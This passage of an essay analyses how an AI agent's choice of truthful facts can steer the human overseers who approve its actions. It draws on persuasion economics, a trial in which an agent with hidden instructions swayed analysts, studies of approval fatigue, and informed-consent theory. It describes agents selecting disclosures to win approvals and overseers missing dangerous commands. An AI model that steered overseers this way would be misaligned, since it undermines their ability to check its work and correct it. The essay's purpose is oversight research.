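Selecting what information someone receives can sway even a perfect reasoner, whereas framing works only on people who aren't fully rational. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow give the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses what kind of investigation to run, but must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works.

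With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With one that always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and clears only four out of every seven innocent people:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

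Half of the people in the first row are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

The prosecutor can't do any better, because the judge's beliefs have to be right on average:

sum over results *r* of P(*r*) × P(guilty given *r*) = P(guilty)

Here that is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. At least half of the people convicted must be guilty, and only 30 people are guilty, so the judge can convict at most 60. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because they decide correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if they had acquitted everyone.

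The same trick works on the duty manager. Imagine 200 cities like the one in the example, where a switch would release lead in 20, and suppose that no pipe test is available. Each agent knows from its file whether its city is dangerous. By the values used earlier, a manager should approve the switch if the risk is below about 4.8% (one in 21). An agent that wanted approvals could adopt a rule: report "no clear sign of danger" in all 180 safe cities and in the 9 dangerous ones where the signs are least clear. Only one in 21 of those 189 cities is dangerous, so managers who know the rule have just enough reason to approve. The 180 good switches are worth +1,800 points and the 9 bad ones −1,800, so the managers gain nothing overall, although the files contained information worth 9 points per city.

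Even an honest agent, which doesn't want approvals for their own sake, needs a standard for when to write "no clear sign of danger", and that standard determines which cities switch. If developers had rewarded the agent whenever people approved its requests, its standard might have drifted toward the prosecutor's without the agent writing anything false.

### Why skeptical listeners can force out the facts

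An older result in economics is more reassuring. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that someone who can stay silent but can't lie may end up revealing everything.

Suppose inspectors give restaurants hygiene scores from 1 to 5, each equally common, and each restaurant can choose whether to display its certificate. If diners assume that a restaurant with no certificate on display is average, a 3, then those with a 4 or 5 will display theirs. The average among the rest is now 2, so those with a 3 display theirs too. The remaining 1s and 2s average 1.5, so the 2s also display theirs. Only the 1s have nothing to gain, so diners can infer that a restaurant with no certificate on display scored a 1.

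This works only if diners know that the restaurant has a score and that it would rather have a high one than a low one. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process stops early if the speaker might have nothing to disclose. If inspectors had visited only half of the restaurants, diners who saw no certificate would guess a score of about 2.6, and restaurants with a 1 or 2 could hide among those with no score. People also tend to be too trusting. When Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had people play this kind of game in a laboratory, those with low numbers often kept quiet, and the listeners guessed too high.

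The duty manager is in a worse position than any of these listeners. A diner can notice that a certificate is missing, but a manager who has never heard of pipe tests can't notice that the report doesn't mention one. Treating every omission as bad news wouldn't help either, because the agent leaves out nearly everything for lack of space, and the manager would end up refusing every request.

The manager can still ask an open question, such as "What have you left out that might change my mind?" An honest agent that understood the manager would have to mention the test. Grossman and Milgrom's result then partly applies again, because the manager can ask without knowing what is missing. But the answer is another short summary, and the agent also chooses what goes into it.

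### Analysts whose agent had a hidden preference

*Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, directly tested how far an honest but one-sided agent can steer experts. The researchers recruited 50 people who professionally estimate cause and effect from data. The participants spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out whether an advisory program had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then had to recommend either expanding the program to all farms or ending it.

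The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels, adjusted for other differences | Compare how much they changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative | Only the enrolled farms |
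| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the program | Expand it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. Hidden instructions told the agent which side to take, and also to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Because the side was assigned at random, people whose agent favored one option can be compared with people whose agent favored the other, since nothing else differs systematically between them.

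In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time on the first four decisions, compared with 50% by chance. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent opposed it. Of the participants who had already taken a position that the agent then argued against, 60% switched.

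The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but if it is right, an agent can leave the final question to the overseer and still largely settle it through earlier choices about method.

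The agent got this influence by arguing for only one option. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other, and in 39% of decisions participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The trial's design limits what it shows about honest agents. Both options were always defensible, so going along with the agent wasn't a mistake, and an analyst with no strong view had little reason to resist. People might push back harder against a bad option. The agent was also told to argue for one side, unlike an agent meant to let the overseer choose freely. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started.

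People also had a good reason to listen to the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of the analyses people did without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with the agent.

Still, the trial shows that an agent can steer an overseer while making only honest statements. Removing the hidden instructions doesn't make the agent neutral, either. When the researchers ran it with no assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. They didn't test how hard it would have argued for those options, but if thousands of overseers consult the same model, the overseers may all be leaning the same way without knowing it.

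### People who don't notice the influence

The analysts gave little sign of knowing what had happened. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the analysts had been persuaded, in which case the view had become theirs, or had just gone along.

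Experience doesn't seem to make people better at noticing when a price has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents and students listings with altered prices. The false prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property and the neighborhood.

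*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examines the influence of AI summaries of Amazon reviews. In the study, 278 people saw four products, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product three times: after reading its description, after reading either an AI summary or some customer reviews, and after reading the other. The summaries and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted.

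When the summaries and reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had expected the summaries to have more influence. The summaries had much more influence when people read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries influenced people more than positive ones did.

Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. The researchers infer that people underestimate how much summaries affect them. The evidence is indirect, because someone can find a text unhelpful and still know that it influenced them. Shoppers could also use the original reviews to correct a first impression, whereas the duty manager reads the agent's summary first and will probably never open the file.

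### Influence and manipulation

A defender of the agent can reply that none of this is manipulation. As Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein point out in *Nudge* (2008), a cafeteria has to put some dish at the front of the line, and more people will take whichever dish is there. If every possible arrangement influences people, then influence alone can't be wrong.

That seems right, but it doesn't explain how the agent picks the arrangement. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) define manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of hidden objectives, often by exploiting a person's biases and emotional weaknesses. They had 233 people discuss everyday problems with an AI adviser that either tried to help or secretly promoted a worse option. In scenarios such as a fight with a close friend, people moved to a harmful option about 42%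 of the time with the biased advisers and 13% with the helpful one. Giving the biased adviser a set of established psychological tactics made little difference to how often people moved.

Most people called the biased advisers helpful, so an overseer's satisfaction is no evidence that the agent didn't manipulate them. A better test is whether the influence would still work if the agent explained it. Suppose the agent opens with the nine chances in ten and the manager asks why. If the agent says "Because that is the most likely result," the manager can accept or dispute the reason. But most managers would discard the report and start again if the answer were "Because you approve more often when I put it that way." The agent in Anthropic's trial is harder to classify, since it sincerely tried to make the best honest case, but the participants didn't know that a coin flip had decided which side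 it argued.

This distinction matters for deciding whether to blame the agent, but it matters less to the city, because a manager who approves the switch takes the same 10% risk of lead whether the report was innocently one-sided or manipulative.

### Fixed rules, several summaries and varied wording

One remedy is to set the rule for selecting facts before the agent knows the case, so that it can't tailor the selection to a particular answer. The city could require every report to state the worst plausible harm, the cheapest way to learn more, and who would be hurt even if the plan worked. These requirements would bring the lead, the test and the dialysis patients into the report, but such a rule is easy to write after seeing the case.

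Even a rule fixed in advance can serve the aims of whoever picks it. The prosecutor commits to an investigation before knowing who is guilty, and the judge knows exactly how it works, yet the prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty people. The overseer's side should therefore write the rule, though the agent will still have some freedom in applying it, for example in judging which harm is the worst plausible one.

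Another remedy is to have several agents summarize the file separately. If the manager would give the same answer to every summary, the choice between them probably doesn't matter. If not, the manager learns that the decision depends on what the report includes. Three reports of 180 words take a little over two minutes to read, so the duty manager would have time to read them.

The benefit depends on how independent the summaries are. If each of the three has an independent 30% chance of missing the dialysis clinic, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If they come from copies of one model that always miss the same things, the chance is still 30%. The 91% agreement between runs in Anthropic's trial suggests that copies of one model would often overlook the same things. It would be better to use different models, or to instruct the copies to argue for different options.

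The agents also need to go back to the file, because several readers of one selection can all make the same mistake. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found this with AI models as readers. They selected and ordered true posts about news events to suggest rumors that the posts didn't establish. One set of posts placed a police officer near the start of the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. The model reading them concluded that he was the first victim, which no post had stated. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of such rumors, and a majority vote among five readers still accepted more than half.

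Giving both the nine chances in ten and the one in ten isn't necessarily neutral. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality figures leaned toward surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures. The agent could instead use the two wordings to check how settled the manager's answer is. If the manager approves after reading one sentence and hesitates after reading the other, they probably need more time or more facts. An agent that sends many requests could also randomize which sentence comes first. Each report would still influence its reader, but not always in the same direction.

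### Aiming for the informed choice

The agent could also accept that its summary will steer the overseer, and try to steer them toward the choice they would make if they had absorbed the whole file. This is the same as minimizing the loss defined earlier. Unlike the other remedies, it gives the agent a reason the overseer would presumably endorse for preferring one truthful summary over another.

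Taken literally, though, it makes the report almost unnecessary. If the agent calculates that a fully informed manager would test the pipes, then "Test first" is an ideal report, provided the manager follows it. The manager adds nothing to the decision, so any mistake the agent has made about the chemistry or the manager's values affects it unchecked.

A better version accounts for the chance that the agent is wrong. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the manager would object to any switch that endangers dialysis patients. If the agent leaves out the clinic and the manager does care, the loss is 7.5 points, so the expected loss from the omission is 1.5 points. The sentence about the clinic takes a few seconds to read and is clearly worth including, even though the agent thinks it probably won't change anything. The same reasoning supports including the best argument against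 the recommendation, as the report-writing procedure already requires.

There may not always be a single informed choice to aim for. The physicians in the cancer experiment understood survival rates, and the wording still affected them. A manager who read all 2,000 pages might also decide differently depending on whether the chapters on by-products or those on lead came first. If the agent expects that, it can't settle the matter by predicting what an informed manager would want. It can give the manager both descriptions, say that people tend to choose differently depending on which one they read, and ask which choice the manager would stand by after reading both.

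## What reviewers catch when they read approval requests

So far the duty manager has had one report to read, but an agent that runs a waterworks would also ask for approval of many smaller actions. Suppose it sends forty requests a day to change a dose, flush a main or take a pump out of service, and nearly all of them are fine. Switching to chloramine means adding ammonia, so the switch might reach the manager as the thirty-first request of the day: "Start ammonia feed, 0.5 mg/L."

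Before August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code by default asked software developers for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. The company's engineers call the problem *approval fatigue*, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

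A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 of them. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to know which requests are bad.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the tester saw a permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

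Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6%. Anthropic put the same commands to *auto mode*, in which an AI model checks each action instead of asking the user. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like *habituation*, in which a reaction fades when something keeps happening without consequence, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The late group may include more people who click through prompts quickly, since they reach the fiftieth sooner, and Anthropic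 doesn't say how it decided when to swap in the dangerous command.

The early figure is more striking because five in six testers approved a dangerous command before they had much time to get tired. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests, not understood the command, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual users, so it had a commercial reason to make manual review look bad. Real users might also protect their own code better than the testers did. But even if they caught three times as many of these commands, they would still approve more than half.

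### Habituation over months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same effect over a longer period. They studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

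Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents' submissions didn't get smaller either. The remaining explanations are justified trust, a growing workload, or habituation. Yu and colleagues favor habituation, partly because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

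Better code would produce that pattern too, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates during the period. However, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and the date made little difference, which is evidence against better code being the whole explanation. Workload probably matters as well. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog.

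### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

Claude Code also shows users a plan of what it intends to do before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are evidently willing to reject what Claude Code proposes.

Plans are rarer than commands, which should limit habituation, and they are also easier to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains, and an alert reader who sees only the prompt can't tell what that is. The study examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. (A few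 reports involved both.)

People may also care more about what a plan contains. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. Reviewers can spot all of these problems in a plan before the agent starts work, when changing course is easy, but they can seldom spot any of them in a single command.

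Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than the rest. This may be because the heaviest users hear about more incidents and also have more prompts to get through.

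Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and rejecting one may just mean "do it the other way", which could explain the 39%. The figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one, because Anthropic didn't plant any.

Even readers who engage with a plan can be subject to another form of anchoring. People are more likely to agree with a system's answer when they see it before forming their own. This may be part of why the analysts in Anthropic's trial so often took their agent's side. Readers who are shown a plan may consider only whether it is acceptable, and not what they would have done themselves.

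Approving a plan can make people scrutinize the agent's later actions less, if they trust the agent to follow the plan. Suppose the duty manager approved "test the pipes, then switch" in March. When the request to start the ammonia feed arrives in June, the manager may remember approving the switch and not check the test results.

### The rules of thumb developers use

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, and 63% sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. Nearly half of the interviewees, however, described partial understanding or none, and one said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me."

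People who can't see what an agent is doing need some other way to decide, and most of them look at what kind of request it is:

| Response to a request | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More likely to approve if it only reads | 98% |
| More likely to approve in an isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to approve if the access has clear limits | 81% |
| Less likely to approve if it deletes files | 69% |
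| Less likely to approve if it doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never give access to sensitive data | 62% |
| Would never give administrator (root) access | 56% |

These rules are sensible and take seconds to apply, but they work less well when an ordinary kind of action has an unusual consequence. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. It had stayed within its permissions, so a rule about the limits of access wouldn't have caught the problem.

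The ammonia request would meet most of these rules. It fits the agent's job and changes one setting by a small amount. The manager could also turn the feed off again, but that wouldn't take back any lead that had already reached people's taps.

Just under half of the respondents said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said of the change, "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring." These are self-reports from people who chose to take part, so respondents may be less careful than they say. Anthropic's testers did much worse than these answers suggest.

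### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. When a machine takes over the ordinary work, the people who supervise it get less practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are badly prepared for the rare, difficult cases when they have to step in.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue, roughly, that agents produce more material than anyone can follow, so overseers rely on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent explanations. In their account, the agent also does the work that used to keep the overseer's skills and knowledge fresh, which leaves the overseer less able to judge the next request and more reliant on shortcuts.

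The agent's training then makes things worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired overseer who approves whatever is easy to skim will teach the agent to write confident, oversimplified reports, even if nobody intends it.

The evidence supports only part of the argument. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research, on interviews in which developers said they felt distant from the code they had to review, and on complaints about how dull the work is. They also cite an early study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. This is good evidence that people lean on automation and find it hard to monitor. But the essay study didn't test people supervising an agent, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility, not something they have observed. We still lack a study that follows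 overseers for months and measures whether they get worse at spotting bad requests, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on this.

Anthropic's result doesn't show whether reviewers lose skill at catching flaws over months. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it is closer to tiredness, which a break might cure, than to lost skill. Yu and colleagues followed reviewers for months, but measured their approvals and comments, not how many flaws they caught.

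Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person using a search engine judges the results at leisure, while an overseer has to authorize actions partway through a task. The difference is real, but people may adapt in another way. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from reading prompts to watching the agent work.

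The duty manager never knew corrosion chemistry, but could lose the familiarity with the plant that comes from setting doses by hand. A manager with that experience might pause at the ammonia request simply because the plant has never used ammonia, but one who has spent two years approving the agent's settings might not remember that.

### How much agent activity people look at

Safety reviewers at Anthropic read about 50 agent transcripts each week, from a total that Pistillo and colleagues estimate at 50 to 100 million on the company's most-used internal platform. They also calculate that OpenAI sends 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding agents' work to people for review, or at most one case in 10,000. These figures cover dedicated safety review, which usually happens after the agent has acted, and exclude engineers checking the work of their own agents.

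The companies' reviewers see a small sample of cases, nearly all chosen by automated monitors. It is unclear how well they judge those cases. Outside testers have measured what the monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who read the flagged cases. Anthropic said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

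A small team can also fall behind. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, a team reading 50 a week would need almost two years to clear them, though it could presumably work faster in an emergency.

### Would fewer requests restore attention?

The obvious response is to ask people less often and only about things that matter. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a version of this in which the agent acts freely within set limits, groups related actions for review, and saves the overseer's attention for decisions that need human judgment.

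Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automatic check wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped (the second figure comes from only 52 cases). At those rates, if the check sent everything it stopped to a person, that person would see about 48 requests instead of 10,000. About eight of the 48 would be dangerous, and the other two dangerous actions would never reach the person. Someone who knows that one request in six is dangerous has a much better reason to read each one than someone who expects one in a thousand.

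Some evidence suggests that people respond to this. Nearly two-thirds of Salerno's respondents said they look more closely at unexpected requests. In the experiment with the consequence screen, each volunteer saw only 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People rejected 45% of the unsafe requests even with the ordinary short prompt. That is more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, though the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

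Salerno and colleagues describe a less hopeful result from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Letting people set rules in advance about consequences stopped less overreach than asking about every action, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Auto mode mostly replaces the person, so its success shows that a machine can take over routine approvals, but not that people then do better with the requests that remain.

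A direct test would give people the same dangerous request after a random number of harmless ones. The closest evidence comes from early in Anthropic's sessions, when testers had seen few prompts and still caught only about 17%. Fewer requests would probably help, but this evidence suggests that most misses have another cause. Even if "Start ammonia feed, 0.5 mg/L" were the only message the duty manager received all week, the manager could not learn from it that the feed might put lead in the water.

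## How much an approver has to understand

If the duty manager approves "Start ammonia feed, 0.5 mg/L", the plant's log will show that a person authorized the switch to chloramine. The entry will look the same whether or not the manager spent a week studying the file.

One way to tell whether an approval is more than a formality is to ask whether the approver would have rejected a bad plan. Claude Code's users approved 97% of ordinary prompts, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. If those rates applied to the same people, approval would be only about 1.13 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one. Someone who thought a command was 90% likely to be safe should raise that estimate to 91% after learning that a reviewer had approved it.

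An overseer's approval can be meaningful for three reasons. The overseer may understand the matter well enough to judge it. They may be able to check the claims that the recommendation depends on, as a computer can check a proof that nobody has followed. Or they may have good reason to trust whoever is advising them. Most real approvals probably rest on a mix of all three. In medicine, doctors and courts have long had to work out how much a patient must understand before a signature counts as consent.

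### Authorizing and merely agreeing

A well-known account of informed consent comes from Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. They think the term has two meanings. In one, consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. In the other, it is an *autonomous authorization*, which a patient gives by meeting four conditions:

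1. The patient has substantial understanding.
2. Other people don't substantially control the choice.
3. The patient acts intentionally.
4. The patient authorizes a professional to do something.

The chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* distinguishes authorizing from assenting. A patient who gives in to a doctor's orders assents, much as a child submits to a school principal's punishment. A patient who authorizes a treatment exercises their right to decide, gives the doctor permission to go ahead, and takes on some responsibility for what follows. Patients therefore have to understand both what they are authorizing and that they are authorizing it.

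Consent can satisfy one meaning without satisfying the other. In one of the chapter's examples, a 19-year-old called Carol decides after careful thought to give a kidney to her injured twin, and does so in a state where the age of consent for surgery is 21. She has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, under a North Carolina law, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not.

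The ammonia approval resembles the North Carolina form. It satisfies the plant's rules, but the manager doesn't know that it authorizes a 10% chance of lead in the water. A manager who approves the pipe test after reading the 180-word report knows the options, the risk of lead and the danger to dialysis patients, and is missing only the chemistry. Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial understanding, so that gap probably doesn't matter. Millum and Bromwich write in *Informed Consent* that this standard covers the facts the person would consider relevant to the decision, which is close to what "decision-relevant" means for a report.

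But the standard only tests whether the decision is the manager's own, so a manager could meet it and still miss a mistake. If a report wrongly put the lead risk at 1%, a manager who understood it perfectly and approved the switch because of it would have given what looks like proper authorization to a bad plan.

### Protection against deception and coercion

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks this account expects too much of consent. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), she points out that people consent to an action *under a description*, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to everything the description implies or the action causes. At Alder Hey Hospital in Liverpool, some parents agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and then learned that the hospital had taken organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill writes that, as a point of logic,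 the parents were right to say they had not agreed to the removal of organs. Similarly, a manager who agrees to an ammonia feed has not agreed to dissolve the scale in the city's pipes.

Adding more detail doesn't solve this, because there is always more to add and too much detail overwhelms the reader. *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) argues that consent can never be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always better. For O'Neill, the purpose of consent is to give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient. She recommends giving patients a small amount of accurate, relevant information at first, letting them get more whenever they want it and, where possible, letting them withdraw their consent later.

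This suits the pipe test well, because the manager can read a short report, open the evidence behind any sentence, and stop the test on any of the 90 days. But it suits the switch badly. A manager who has never heard of lead scale has no reason to ask about it, so the approach works only if the agent mentions lead in its first few sentences. The manager also can't withdraw an approval after people have drunk the water. O'Neill acknowledges the same limit in surgery, where a patient can't withdraw consent after an appendix has been removed.

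Another, more basic mismatch is that patients accept risks to their own bodies, while the manager accepts them for a whole city. O'Neill herself says that informed consent is useless for choosing public health policies, such as those on water purity, which can't vary with each resident's choice. A doctor may have to respect a patient's foolish choice if the patient wasn't misled. But the city needs the manager to stop bad plans, and the manager could still approve one without being deceived or coerced.

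Even in medicine, informed consent seems to do more than prevent deception. If a patient misunderstands a serious risk after an excellent explanation, most people think the doctor should try again, although nobody has deceived the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses this objection and notes that defenders of the deception view can also appeal to other reasons for requiring consent.

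Millum and Bromwich combine parts of both views by separating what a researcher must disclose from what a volunteer must understand. They compare two drug trials in which volunteers are told about risks A and B and that there may be unknown risks. In the first trial, nobody yet knows that the drug also has risk C. In the second, the researcher knows about C but doesn't disclose it. Both groups of volunteers understand the same things, but only those in the first trial have given valid consent. Disclosure must therefore have a purpose besides understanding, and Millum and Bromwich say this purpose is to prevent a kind of illegitimate control. An agent may then have to make more information available than the overseer has to absorb. A manager should be able to see the orthophosphate measurements, but can make a real decision without opening them.

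### What patients and trial volunteers understand

Medicine also has decades of data on what people understand when they sign. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies of people who had joined clinical trials, or whose children had:

| What participants understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
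| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| What a placebo (a dummy treatment) is for | 53.3% |
| Randomization (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

Only 54.9% of the people who signed could name at least one risk. The figures had not improved in 30 years. They partly measure memory, because some researchers questioned people right after they signed and others waited years.

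Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that used written questionnaires. Understanding of randomization ranged from 10% to 96%, and in one study only 7% of participants understood the side effects. They conclude that only a small minority understood randomization, placebos and risks, but their own table shows that majorities often did. In one of the studies, about half of the participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% scored high on a test. Overseers' judgments of their own understanding may be no more reliable.

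People invited to join a clinical trial tend to understand least well the facts that count against taking part. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* studied 80 men invited to join a prostate cancer trial. More than 80% of them knew that the trial compared two treatments and that they could decline, but fewer than half answered correctly about the trial's risks or its unproven nature.

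Randomization is a good example of a missing concept. In interviews for *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, one patient correctly recalled that a computer would choose the treatment at random, but then explained that staff would enter the patient's condition and the computer would work out which treatment was more appropriate. A staff member described patients who agreed to join a trial and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?" These patients had heard the word "random" and fitted it to what they expected from a doctor. The duty manager could easily misunderstand "weaker oxidant" in the same way.

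People who misunderstand what they are asked to approve also tend to answer differently. In *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research*, people read a consent form for a trial and answered two questions about it. Of those who got both right, 65% would enroll a family member, compared with 94% of those who got both wrong. The misunderstanding may not have caused the difference, since people who are inclined to say yes may read less carefully. Either way, a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that people understood.

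### Changes that raised understanding

Consent forms are an easy target. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, describe them as long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade reading level. Redesigning them helps in some cases:

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| A comic about a heart-valve procedure | 11.3 of 14 | 12.8 of 14 |
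| A revised section of key information (question on randomization) | 44% correct | 59% correct |
| A video for young people invited to join a study | 25.4 points | 25.4 points |

The comic comes from *Medical graphics to improve patient understanding and anxiety*, a randomized trial with about 300 patients. The comic helped those with impaired cognition most, by 1.8 points compared with 1.0 for the rest, and made patients less anxious. The revised key information comes from the consent-form experiments just described. The video comes from *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video*, where nearly 15% of the young people didn't understand why they were signing a consent form. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, those who didn't understand may not have known that they were authorizing anything.

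Moving the consent form to a screen doesn't seem to reduce understanding and may improve it. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* reviewed 20 comparisons with paper forms, and in each one people understood the electronic version better or about as well. Longer discussion looks more promising than video or computer presentations. James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials in 2004 and found that longer discussions had clearly improved understanding in three of the five trials that tested them, while video or computer presentations had done so in only three of twelve.

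These gains are useful but fairly small; the comic's was about a tenth of the scale. Better design probably helps most when the reader already knows the concepts and the form made the facts hard to find. A manager who has ten minutes and doesn't know what an oxidant is would benefit more from being able to ask questions.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

Someone can hold the right to decide and still have little influence over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects, at least one of which would be terrible for the boss. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. The best project for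 the boss is worth *B* to the boss. The subordinate's favorite is worth α*B* to the boss on average, where α, which is at most 1, measures how well their interests match.

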